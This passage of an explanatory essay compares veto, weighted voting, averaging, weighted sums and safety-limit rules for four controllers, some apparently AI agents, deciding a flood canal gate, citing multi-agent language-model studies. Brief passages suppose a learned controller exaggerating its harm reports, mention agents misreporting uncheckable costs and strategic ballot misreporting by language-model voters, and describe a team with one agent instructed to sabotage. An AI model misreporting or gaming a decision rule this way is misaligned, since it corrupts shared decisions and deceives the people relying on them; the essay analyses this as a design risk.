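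The *Nakamura number* measures how many options a voting rule can handle before such a cycle becomes possible. A group of voters is "winning" if it can replace one option with another, and the Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member who belongs to all of them. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) sets out the theorem that Nakamura proved in 1979, which assumes that no voter's own ranking runs in a circle. Under that assumption, at least one option is certain to be safe from replacement, whatever the voters' rankings, only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number.

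If *q* of *n* voters with equal votes must agree, the number is *n* ÷ (*n* − *q*), rounded up. With four controllers and three votes needed, it is 4. That rule is safe for up to three options, so it is not safe for the canal gate, which has four.

Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, show that the number is infinite exactly when at least one voter has a veto. No option can then replace another unless the veto holder prefers it, and the holder's ranking has no cycles. A single veto is therefore enough to prevent cycles, so a city doesn't need to give all four controllers a veto for that purpose. If only the hospital had one, with the same 10-point margin, it would block the unprepared opening and leave the other two available.

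The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the surviving option is a good one. When all four controllers must agree to a change, none of the three Pareto-optimal options can be replaced, and one of them is keeping the gate shut. A gate that is shut when the storm starts therefore stays shut. The scores in the canal-gate example wouldn't produce a cycle even if three votes were enough, so a veto isn't needed to prevent one there.

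### Six evaluators and six proposals

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) compares a veto with other rules for combining the judgements of language models. Six evaluators, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, judged six designs for a *Byzantine consensus protocol*, a method for computers to agree on one result even if some of them are faulty or malicious. Each evaluator specialised in novelty, correctness, simplicity, resistance to attack, proof technique or efficiency.

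All six proposals met the study's hard constraints before the judging began. They tolerated faults in just under a third of the computers, kept the number of messages within bounds, and included complete proofs and an explanation of at most 500 words. For each proposal, an evaluator gave a score between 0 and 1 from a fixed questionnaire, a recommendation to accept or veto, and any specific objections. The researchers then applied four rules to the proposals.

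| Rule | How it works | Accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous veto | One veto rejects a proposal | 0 |
| Weighted scoring | Equal weights; accepts an average of at least 0.6 | 6 |
| SECP v1.0 | Several tests, described below | 2 |
| SECP v2.0 | The same tests with adjusted settings | 3 |

Every proposal drew at least one veto. Evaluators concerned with proofs objected to the efficient designs, those concerned with efficiency objected to the designs with clear proofs, and those concerned with simplicity objected to new mechanisms. Weighted scoring let high scores offset these objections.

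The evaluators themselves designed the first intermediate protocol after the veto had rejected everything. It works as follows:

1. It keeps only the proposals that are Pareto-optimal on the evaluators' scores.
2. It rejects any proposal that some evaluator scored far below that evaluator's favourite.
3. It looks for enough support over several rounds, relaxing the requirement as the rounds pass.
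4. It counts only objections that name a specific, checkable defect, and accepts nothing while one remains unresolved.
5. It rejects whatever has not passed when the rounds run out.

For the second version, the evaluators adjusted settings such as how far a score could fall below the favourite's. Five of the six approved the revision, which needed four approvals, and it passed external checks. The second version accepted the same two proposals and one more, which the paper reports as a 50 percent increase.

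This was a single run, and it tested software protocols rather than physical infrastructure. Nobody established which proposals should have been accepted, so accepting six is not necessarily better than accepting none. The researchers had asked the evaluators for a protocol that accepted more proposals than the veto did, which makes the rise from zero less surprising. The run does show that a veto can block every option even when all of them meet the hard constraints, as happened with the prepared opening of the canal gate.

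De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz consider unanimity defensible in safety-critical settings, despite the risk of deadlock, because accepting a bad proposal there is worse than rejecting a good one. Their argument holds if rejection leaves the system safe, which it doesn't at the canal. The intermediate protocols have the same weakness because they also reject a proposal when time runs out.

### Faulty readings and exaggerated harm

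Under a veto, a single bad measurement can block a sound plan. If the hospital's fuel gauge reads empty when the tank is full, its controller may block the prepared opening because the generators seem unable to run. If each of four controllers has an independent 2 percent chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. With ten controllers it is about 18 percent. Each controller's error rate would probably be higher in a flood, when water and power cuts damage sensors.

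A veto is also hard to apply when a controller doesn't answer. If the gate opens only when every controller agrees, one broken data link keeps it shut. If it opens unless a controller objects, a hospital that loses its connection can no longer block an opening that would harm it.

A veto also rewards exaggeration. Opening the gate halfway raises the hospital's harm from 60 to 65, which is too little to justify a block, but the hospital's controller could block the action by reporting 71. A learned policy might come to exaggerate without anyone intending it, because reporting more harm leads to fewer actions against its own system. The Santander study offers no evidence on how well its rules resist such behaviour, because all six evaluators were meant to cooperate and the researchers ran no adversarial tests.

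### When two prohibitions block each other

A written prohibition acts as a standing veto. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a language model plays the lead agent in a city's flood response. Its instructions forbid any infrastructure command, such as starting a pump, while another agent reports that the power grid is overloaded.

The example is a fictional scenario from CL-Bench, which tests whether language models follow rules and use facts supplied in their instructions. In it, a levee is seeping, the flood level is critical and a substation is overloaded. The expected response is to withhold pump commands, order an evacuation and alert the national disaster agency. A small language model at first missed 6 of the case's 33 requirements, but met all 33 after Jin and colleagues' method revised its answer. The scores don't measure whether following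 the instructions would have limited a flood.

The ban is understandable, because starting large pumps could bring down a struggling grid. But it covers a whole type of command regardless of effect. Read literally, it also forbids switching a pump off, which would relieve the grid, and moving a gate, which may need little power.

The prohibition applies in only one direction, and the model can still evacuate people and call for help. A mutual block would need a second rule. Suppose the grid is overloaded because a flooded substation is out of service, and the power controller may not reconnect that substation until its site is dry. The pumps then can't run until the grid recovers, and the grid can't recover until the pumps clear the water. The site stays flooded, even though each rule is sensible on its own.

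Engineers can look for such loops before a storm by listing what must happen before each forbidden action is allowed, then checking whether the chain leads back to its start. They can break this loop by giving the pumps their own generator, or by letting the power controller disconnect other customers first.

### Repairing the veto

Requiring a reason for each veto would help most with faulty readings. If the hospital controller had to cite its fuel gauge, someone could check the reading against the last delivery. The traffic controller's objection to the prepared opening would still stand, because closing the underpass does make queues longer. The requirement could also exclude sound objections that nobody can put in checkable form, and a controller could still refuse to drop its objection. In the Santander protocols, an objection stood until the evaluator that raised it withdrew it or accepted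 the reply.

A time limit stops one objection from holding the gate forever, but even a short delay can defeat a plan. Tsebelis notes that Britain's House of Lords, which can delay bills but not veto them, has stopped some by delaying them until an election. Suppose preparation takes 30 minutes and water will reach the substation in 35. A veto that expires after 10 minutes leaves only 25, which is not enough. The limit would have to be under 5 minutes, or preparation would have to start while the objection stands. Starting early is usually better, since staff can reopen a dry road or switch off a generator much more easily than they can remove water from an underpass.

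Two other repairs change what a controller may block. One extends the veto to inaction, so that a controller can object to keeping the gate shut if that would push its own system past its safety limit. The other confines every veto to those limits, so that a controller can't block an option merely because it makes its own system somewhat worse off. Here is who would block each option under the different combinations:

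| Veto rule | Keep shut | Open halfway | Open fully | Open after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point margin, actions only | Nobody | Traffic | Traffic, hospital | Traffic |
| 10-point margin, plus inaction | Flood, power | Traffic | Traffic, hospital | Traffic |
| Safety limits, actions only | Nobody | Power | Hospital | Nobody |
| Safety limits, plus inaction | Flood, power | Power | Hospital | Nobody |

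Applying the original veto to inaction as well rules out every option. Restricting vetoes to safety limits allows the prepared opening, but the gate can still stay shut by default. Only both changes together leave the prepared opening as the sole option. The veto is then a set of safety limits, and if several options met them, the city would need another rule to choose among those options.

The combined rule also requires time to prepare, because the controllers block every other option. The gate still has to be in some position, so the city needs a *fallback action* for the gate when the controllers don't reach a decision in time. If the fallback is to leave the gate where it is, the flood and power controllers' objections to inaction have no effect.

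## Weighted votes, averaged settings and weighted sums

A veto lets one controller stop a plan that the other three need. A city can avoid this by giving each controller a weight and combining what all four submit. It can count their votes, average the settings they ask for, or add up their harm scores. The same weights can lead to a different gate position under each rule. In the formulas below, *w* is a controller's weight, and the four weights add up to 1.

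| Rule | Each controller submits | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | A vote | Add the *w* of every controller that votes for an option | The option with more than 0.5 |
| Averaged settings | A gate opening *u* | *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃ + *w*₄*u*₄ | That opening |
| Weighted sum | A harm score *h* for each option | *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + *w*₄*h*₄ | The option with the lowest total |

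A *weighted majority* works best when a question has two answers and the controllers voting on it have similar amounts at stake. It needs very little information, because each controller only has to determine which answer is better for its own system.

Averaging works best when the submissions are estimates of one quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It can also work for settings if harm rises smoothly on either side of each controller's preferred setting. In the earlier model with two smooth loss curves, the flood loss is lowest at an opening of 1 and the hospital loss at 0. A plain average gives 0.5 and a total loss of 0.75, not far above the minimum of 0.67. The average would reach the minimum if it counted the hospital's request twice, because the hospital's loss rises twice as steeply.

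A *weighted sum* uses the most information and works best when the harm scores of different systems share one scale. It allows *compensation*, meaning a gain in one objective can offset a loss in another.

### Voting on the canal gate

If each controller votes for the option that harms its own system least, flood and power vote to open the gate fully, traffic votes to keep it shut, and the hospital votes for opening after preparation. Flood and power hold 0.60 of the weight, so the gate opens fully. It would also open fully in a straight vote against the prepared plan:

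| | Flood | Traffic | Power | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Harm, open fully after preparation | 12 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Harm, open fully at once | 10 | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| Effect of skipping preparation | −2 | +15 | −5 | +60 |

The flood controller gains 2 points and the power controller gains 5. The hospital loses 60 and passes its safety limit of 70. A vote records only which option a controller prefers, so the flood controller casts its full weight for a 2-point gain, and the hospital can cast only its weight of 0.20 against a 60-point loss.

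The weights also matter less than they appear to. *A toric approach to social choice theory* (2026) defines a weighted voting system by its voters, their weights and a quota, and notes that the smallest winning groups describe it completely. Here those groups are flood with any one other controller, or the other three together. Power, with a weight of 0.25, therefore has the same influence as traffic or the hospital, which each have 0.20. Changing the weights to 0.40 for flood and 0.20 for each of the others would not change the outcome of any vote.

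Raising the quota above 0.60 would stop the flood and power controllers from deciding alone, because any change would need three controllers. But the hospital and traffic controllers couldn't replace full opening with the prepared plan either, so the outcome would depend on which plan came first, a weaker form of the veto's bias towards the status quo.

Voting separately on each part of a plan makes the problem worse. The flood and power controllers would vote to open the gate and then vote against waiting for the road closure, because waiting lowers their scores by a few points. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes a related problem for voters who spread their weight over several topics. The position that wins the weighted vote on one topic may not be part of any package that a majority supports.

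### Adding up the harm

The weighted sum takes the size of each harm into account:

| | Flood | Traffic | Power | Hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gate shut | 21 | 4 | 17.5 | 12 | 54.5 |
| Open halfway | 14 | 12 | 16.25 | 13 | 55.25 |
| Open fully | 3.5 | 14 | 2.5 | 18 | 38 |
| Open fully after preparation | 4.2 | 11 | 3.75 | 6 | 24.95 |

The prepared opening has the best weighted sum by a wide margin, but it can be chosen only if someone proposes it. The plan combines actions by three controllers, so a program that only considers gate positions will never generate it. If nobody proposes it, full opening has the best sum. Compared with keeping the gate shut, full opening reduces weighted harm by 32.5 points for flood and power and adds 16 for traffic and the hospital. The hospital's harm of 90 is still past its limit, but gains elsewhere offset it in the sum.

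### Splitting the difference

Averaging can't express the prepared plan, because the plan is a sequence of actions and only numbers can be averaged. If the options are limited to gate positions, the flood and power controllers request 100 percent and the traffic and hospital controllers request 0, which gives a weighted average of 60 percent.

The scored option nearest to a 60 percent opening is halfway, which has the worst total of the three gate positions, at 55.25. Even if harm fell linearly from halfway to fully open, a 60 percent opening would total about 52, far above the 38 for fully open. Averaging treats the requests for 0 and 100 as estimates of a correct value somewhere in between, but they come from controllers that each try to keep a different site dry, and a gate near the middle sends water to both.

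Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the hospital controller's target is an opening of 40 percent, and the other three requests have a weighted average of 60. Requesting 40 gives an opening of 56 percent, while requesting 0 gives 48, which is closer to its target. The weighted median would remove this incentive when each controller prefers openings closer to its own target. On the canal, however, the median is 100 percent, the same as the majority's choice.

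### How much weight would protect the hospital

An obvious repair is to give the hospital a larger weight. Let its weight be *H*, and scale the other three down in proportion so that the total stays at 1. Without the prepared option, the totals become:

Shut: 53.125 × (1 − *H*) + 60 × *H*

Fully open: 25 × (1 − *H*) + 90 × *H*

Shut has the lower total only if *H* is more than 28.125 ÷ 58.125, or about 0.48, so the hospital would need nearly as much weight as the other three systems combined. When the prepared plan is available, it has the lowest total at every value of *H*, so finding that plan helps the hospital more than any change in the weights.

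The hospital's weight of 0.49 would also apply in every other storm. In one of them, opening the gate might cut flood harm from 45 to 15 and raise hospital harm from 5 to 25, without affecting traffic or power. Under the original weights, the flood gain is worth 10.5 points and the hospital loss 4, so the gate opens. Raising the hospital's weight to 0.49 lowers flood's to 0.22, which makes the gain worth 6.7 points and the loss 9.8. The gate then stays shut, and homes flood to spare the hospital a delay it could easily manage. A fixed weight counts the hospital's first 20 points of harm as much as its last 20, although the last 20 may close its emergency department.

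Some reasonable plans never have the lowest weighted sum of harms, whatever the weights. Suppose a city must choose among three plans that would cause its two districts harms of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). If the first district has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 10 × (1 − *w*), 10*w* and 6. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or less, so the equal plan is never chosen, even though it is Pareto-optimal and many residents might consider it the fairest.

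The sum can be defended here because a city that alternated between the unequal plans would give each district an average harm of 5 per storm, which is better than 6. This argument assumes that storms are frequent and that residents can recover from the harms. If 10 stands for the loss of a hospital, being spared in the next storm is poor compensation for the district.

### Majorities that run in a circle

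Unequal weights don't prevent the kind of cycle that four equal votes can produce. Suppose the controllers rank plans A, B and C as follows:

| Controller | Weight | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.35 | A | B | C |
| Power | 0.25 | B | C | A |
| Traffic and hospital | 0.40 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 0.75 to 0.25, B beats C by 0.60 to 0.40, and C beats A by 0.65 to 0.35. These results form a cycle, even though each controller's own ranking is consistent. If the controllers vote on A and B first and then put the winner against C, the city gets C. Starting with B and C gives A, and starting with C and A gives B, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the plan. The Nakamura number for these weights is 3, so the vote is guaranteed to avoid a cycle only when there are two options.

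Cycles can't occur if the options can be arranged in a line so that each controller has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. Morreau (2014) uses a result by the economist Duncan Black in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* to show that the classic three-way cycle is not single-peaked under any arrangement. The three gate positions meet the condition when ordered from shut to halfway to fully open. A vote on the gate position alone therefore can't produce a cycle, but a vote on plans that also differ in which roads close or which districts lose power might.

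The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any method that turns the rankings of two or more voters into one overall ranking of three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out the conditions that such a method can't meet together:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the overall ranking does too.
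- No single voter's strict preferences always prevail.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two.
- The result is an ordering, never a cycle.

The weighted majority meets the first four, so it must fail the fifth for some rankings. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, strengthen the result by showing that a method meeting the other conditions can produce a cycle through every option. The theorem also applies when one program makes the decision using four criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies it to rankings of AI models, with performance measures in place of voters, and looks for conditions under which cycles disappear.

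### Rankings that depend on hopeless options

One way to guarantee an ordering is to give up the fourth condition. *Lark* (2025), a design for language-model agents that represent different stakeholders, uses a weighted *Borda count*. Each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, multiplied by the voter's weight. At the canal, the prepared opening wins with 2.2 points, against 1.8 for full opening and 1.0 for each of the other two options.

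The order of the two leading plans depends on which losing plans are on the list, even if no controller changes how it ranks those two. Removing the halfway option, which no controller ranks first, leaves the prepared and full openings tied at 1.2. Removing the shut option as well makes full opening win by 0.6 to 0.4.

False reports can also change the result. Suppose all four options are back and the flood controller ranks the prepared opening last, although it is really its second choice. The prepared opening drops from 2.2 points to 1.5, and full opening, the flood controller's favourite, wins. *Lark* describes its voting method as robust to strategic manipulation, which this example contradicts.

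The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting its ranking under any rule that always names one winner, has no dictator, and lets each of at least three options win for some set of rankings. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether language models find these opportunities, using 600 small elections in which a program checks every possible ballot. It doesn't yet report results for language models, but it cites earlier work in which more than 100,000 neural networks learned to manipulate the Borda count fairly easily and had more difficulty with instant-runoff voting, where the weakest option drops out in each round.

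Controllers can also distort a weighted sum, but the 100-point scale limits the distortion. Without the prepared option, full opening beats keeping the gate shut by 16.5 points. If the hospital reported a harm of 100 for opening and 0 for keeping the gate shut, the totals would shift by 14 points and the gate would still open. If traffic did the same, the shift would be 24 points and the gate would stay shut.

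### Which harms can be compared

The sum avoids Arrow's result by using the sizes of harms as well as their order, so it matters whether 10 points of ambulance delay and 10 points of flooded cellars are comparable amounts. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, argue that engineers should settle this first, because the answer largely determines which rule they can justify. They require the rule to respect unanimous preferences and to compare any two outcomes without regard to the others. They then use established theorems to find which rules still make sense when the scales are uncertain.

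| What can be compared | Rule that fits | With the prepared plan | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm is worse, but not by how much | Make the largest harm as small as possible | Prepared | Halfway |
| Changes within one system only | Multiply the improvements on a common benchmark | Prepared | Fully open |
| Changes across systems | Weighted sum | Prepared | Fully open |
| Both changes and absolute levels | Average harm, with an allowance for how unevenly it falls | Prepared | Depends on the allowance |

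The canal-gate results in the table are worked examples, not findings from the paper. The first rule compares the largest harm under each option, which is 70 with the gate shut, 65 with it halfway, 90 with it fully open and 55 with preparation. Stretching part of the scale could change a sum, but the largest harm remains the largest as long as everyone uses the same stretched scale.

The multiplying rule, known as the *Nash* rule, raises each system's improvement over a benchmark to the power of that system's weight and multiplies the four results. The benchmark must be at least as bad for every system as any option. Keeping the gate shut can't be the benchmark, because every other option is worse for traffic. If the benchmark is a harm of 100 for each system, the hospital's improvement is 70 under the prepared plan and 10 under full opening. Doubling the hospital's scale would multiply every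 option's product by the same factor, so the order wouldn't change. But the rule doesn't solve the scaling problem if the parties can't agree on the benchmark. Strictly, it also weakens the requirement to ignore other outcomes, because the benchmark affects every comparison.

In the fourth row, a designer can add γ times the gap between the worst-off system and the average. Without the prepared plan and with equal weights, the gate opens fully if γ is below about 0.27, stays shut between 0.27 and 0.5, and opens halfway above 0.5. Changing γ can therefore produce any of the three gate positions, and no measurement can supply its value. When the prepared plan is included, it wins for every γ from 0 to 1.

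Shilov and colleagues apply the method to irrigation. A regulator can tell that more water helps each farmer but can't easily compare the benefits to farmers growing different crops. This is a reason to use the Nash rule, with water rights as the weights. If the regulator also leaves out the farmers' upfront costs, the rule divides the water in proportion to those rights, as many irrigation schemes already do.

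In the second example, 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters share a road with a fast and a slow route. A plain sum of delays determines how many drivers should take each route, but not which ones. Adding a term for the worst-off commuters favours the long-distance group, who have already lost time on an earlier stretch.

If only changes in the scores are comparable, a city also can't meaningfully claim that the prepared plan "halves the harm", because moving one system's zero point would change the percentage reduction in the total. It can say that going from shut to prepared reduces harm by about 1.8 times as much as going from shut to fully open.

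These theorems assume that only an outcome's costs matter, so they leave out who caused a harm and whether a city has promised never to allow it. A safety limit of 70 doesn't appear in any of the four rows because the limit is fixed, and shifting every score by the same amount would move options across it.

### Who sets the weights

Weights in a sum combine a value judgement with a unit conversion. With weights of 0.20 for hospital harm and 0.35 for flood harm, one point of hospital harm counts as much as 0.57 points of flood harm. If the flood authority changed its scale so that every score doubled, keeping the same policy would require halving its weight relative to the others. The body that defines the scores therefore shares control over the weights, even if a council sets them.

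Officials could choose the weights by answering questions before a storm. If they would accept up to 20 more points of flood harm to spare the hospital 10, the hospital's weight should be twice flood's. Several such questions would show whether a single ratio fits all their answers. One ratio probably wouldn't fit for the hospital, because most people would accept more flood harm to avoid the last points before the hospital closes. Shilov and colleagues accept that politics and social agreement may decide how far to compare costs, and warn that agents may misreport costs that nobody can check.

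When the controllers disagree about a fact, such as whether water will reach the substation, the city should give more weight to those that are usually right, regardless of who has most to lose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes weighting votes by past accuracy or by confidence. It notes that confidence has to be *calibrated*, meaning that a controller claiming 80 percent confidence is right about 80 percent of the time. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports one comparison in which calibrated confidence did only slightly better than uncalibrated confidence or equal votes.

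Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, tested a stricter version on 20 simulated machines that judged whether statements about their surroundings were true. Under the majority rule, the group introduced errors at a rate of 50 percent and corrected errors at a rate of only 8 percent. When a machine instead changed its answer only if two better-equipped machines both disagreed with it, those rates were 2 and 50.8 percent. But the machines were initially wrong 52.7 percent of the time, so majorities should be expected to fail. The researchers also assumed that better-equipped machines make fewer errors, which may not hold in a flood, where the best-placed sensor may be the first one under water.

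### Voters that share a forecast

Majority voting on a factual question works because independent mistakes tend to cancel. If three controllers are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If all three rely on the same rainfall forecast and are wrong only when the forecast is wrong, the majority is still right only 80 percent of the time.

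*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for cases in between. If *N* equal voters have a correlation of ρ between their votes, they are worth

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four voters are worth 1.6, and no number of voters is worth more than 2. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same limit by calculating how much the share of correct votes varies.

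At the canal, the flood and power systems are the most likely pair to share a forecast, since both use predictions of how high the upper stretch will rise. If that forecast is too high, both will vote to open the gate, and their combined weight of 0.60 will reflect a single error. An operator looking at the vote would see only that the two systems agree.

Language models share mistakes even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more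 often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A city that bought its four controllers from four suppliers would therefore gain less protection than it might expect, and that protection could shrink as the models improve.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

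Voting can still work with correlated voters if their wrong answers are spread across many options. In an open-ended mathematics problem, the right answer may get the most votes even when fewer than half the agents find it. Wrong votes can spread much less when the agents are choosing among four gate plans.

### Votes among language-model agents

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 52 designs for systems with several language-model agents. In 68 percent of them, one agent decided or the option with the most votes won. None used a method that always selects an option able to beat every other one head to head, when such an option exists. Ruan and Zhang build such a method into their system. It wouldn't help at the canal because it would choose full opening, which beats each of the other plans by 0.60 to 0.40.

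*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of rules. Three agents, all running the same small Llama 3 model, discussed test questions and chose answers using one of seven rules. Under the four voting rules, agents chose among competing answers. Under the three consensus rules, they revised one shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed, depending on the rule.

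Voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks. Voting's advantage in reasoning ranged from 26.4 points on murder mysteries to 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on multi-step questions. Approval voting, in which an agent can back any number of answers, ended without a decision in 59 percent of cases because the agents tended to approve everything. Gate controllers that approved options this freely would need the fallback action in most storms.

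Whether voting or consensus works better also seems to depend on the model. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting did better with models of 8 billion. The smaller models tended to adopt an early answer without checking it. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) argues that a simple majority doesn't show that a group has settled, because agents may change their answers after a vote. Controllers that vote on moving a flood gate therefore need a rule for when the vote becomes final.

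In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models talked for four rounds before a majority vote decided the answer. The teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of the score they would have reached by always following a member that had the right answer. That standard is demanding because it assumes perfect knowledge of whom to follow. Compared with the best single model, the teams trailed by 0.5 to 2 points on four of the five tests and by 10.5 on the fifth. When told which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four tests.

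The transcripts are more relevant to the canal than the scores are. In one exercise, the team ranked 15 items by their value to astronauts stranded on the Moon, and one agent had the expert reasoning. When that agent explained why a heating unit belonged low on the list, another proposed moving it up to around eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on two of the three exercises, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 between compromise and the shortfall. Such compromises average the agents' positions through conversation, and could leave a gate half open even under a rule that never calculates an average.

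The same habit of compromise offered some protection. When the researchers instructed one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's result barely worsened, possibly because compromise also diluted the bad advice. A city can't easily get this protection without diluting good advice too, unless it knows which controller to trust on which question.

All these tests use questions with correct answers. They are evidence about whether a group of agents would correctly predict that water will reach the substation, but not about how agents whose predictions are all correct would settle a disagreement over whose harm should count.

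## Safety limits first, then trade-offs

Even with perfect forecasts, a vote or a weighted sum can leave the hospital with a harm of 90. A city can prevent this by setting safety limits before it compares anything. At the canal, the procedure would be:

1. Predict the harm to each system under every available option.
2. Discard every option that pushes a system past its limit.
3. Choose among the remaining options by a weighted sum or a ranking.
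4. If no option remains, apply a rule that the city adopted in advance.

The first three steps make up *constrained choice*. If *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the harm to system *i* under option *x*, *w*ᵢ is the system's weight and *L*ᵢ is its limit, the rule is:

minimise *w*₁*h*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*h*₂(*x*) + *w*₃*h*₃(*x*) + *w*₄*h*₄(*x*)

subject to *h*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *L*ᵢ for every system *i*

The *excess* is the amount by which a harm score exceeds its limit, or zero if it doesn't.

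| | Flood excess | Traffic excess | Power excess | Hospital excess | Total excess | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gate shut | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 54.5 |
| Open halfway | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 55.25 |
| Open fully | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| Open fully after preparation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.95 |

Only the prepared opening passes, so the third step has nothing to decide. The limits reject the unprepared opening whatever the weights.

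*Lexicographic choice* ranks objectives strictly and uses each one only to break ties on those above it, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. With objectives *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, option *x* beats option *y* if *f*₁(*x*) is lower than *f*₁(*y*), or if those are equal and *f*₂(*x*) is lower than *f*₂(*y*), and so on. No gain in a lower-ranked objective can make up for any loss in a higher-ranked one.

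Ranking objectives by priority is too strict when applied to raw harm scores. If hospital harm ranked first and preparation were impossible, the gate would stay shut because this would keep hospital harm at 60 instead of 65, despite adding 20 points of flood harm. It works better to rank the amounts by which harms exceed their limits. Every option within the hospital's limit then ties at zero, so the choice among them can depend on the next objective.

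### When every option breaks a limit

If the water rises too fast for preparation, each of the three remaining options exceeds at least one safety limit. Suppose the city has agreed to minimise the excess over the hospital's limit first, then the total excess over the other systems' limits, then the weighted harm. Full opening is rejected because it exceeds the hospital's limit by 20. Halfway opening is then chosen because its total excess is 15, compared with 30 for keeping the gate shut. The prepared opening ranks first whenever it is available, so the city can use the same rule in both situations.

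The hospital's priority doesn't affect this result, because halfway opening has the lowest total excess anyway. If halfway opening caused a power harm above 70 instead of 65, full opening would have the lowest total excess, but the hospital's priority would rule it out.

Halfway opening has a weighted harm of 55.25, compared with 38 for full opening. It reduces hospital harm by 25 points and traffic harm by 10, but increases flood harm by 30 and power harm by 55. In a plain weighted sum, no hospital weight would make halfway opening the best choice. With the other weights scaled in proportion, it beats full opening only if the hospital's weight is above about 0.53, and at those weights keeping the gate shut beats both.

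Whether this trade-off is justified depends on what the limit of 70 represents. If the hospital has to turn away emergency patients at that point, a flooded substation and more flooded homes may be worth accepting. If 70 is a round number that a committee agreed on, the city is accepting serious damage to keep the hospital five points below a limit that nobody can measure that precisely. The substation also supplies the hospital, so a score that covers only the first few hours could leave out the danger of running on generators for days. Without good evidence that the hospital loses essential functions near 70, full opening is probably the better choice.

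Using a different rule can change the choice in the same emergency. Minimising the largest single excess also selects halfway opening. Minimising the number of broken limits leaves halfway and full opening tied at one each, and full opening is then selected because it causes less weighted harm.

The controllers should look for a partial version of the safe plan before applying any of these rules. Starting the generators takes much less time than clearing a road. If starting them by itself reduced the hospital's harm under full opening from 90 to 70, full opening would meet every limit.

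### Limits on uncertain outcomes

Preparation can fail. Suppose that one time in ten the ambulances don't get the new route or the generators don't start, and the hospital's harm reaches 90. The expected harm is:

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36

That is well below 70, so a limit on expected harm allows the prepared opening. A *chance constraint* instead caps the probability of breaking the limit. A 5 percent cap rules out the prepared opening, which has a 10 percent chance of a breach. Limiting only the average lets nine good outcomes offset one bad one, which is the kind of compensation the safety limit was supposed to prevent.

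But the cap leaves the city with no acceptable option, since the other three are certain to break some limit. If the city then ranked the options strictly by the hospital's expected excess, it would open the gate halfway, because that option has no expected hospital excess and the prepared opening has 2 points. This would be a poor choice, because the city would accept a certain 15-point breach at the substation to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a breach at the hospital. If the city instead ranked the options by their chance of breaking any limit, it would choose the prepared opening, which has a 10 percent chance compared with 100 percent for the others. A city that caps probabilities therefore needs an emergency rule that also takes probabilities into account.

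It also matters when the controllers detect a failure. If they detect failed preparation while the gate has yet to move, they can reconsider the other options. This makes the hospital safer, although those options still break limits.

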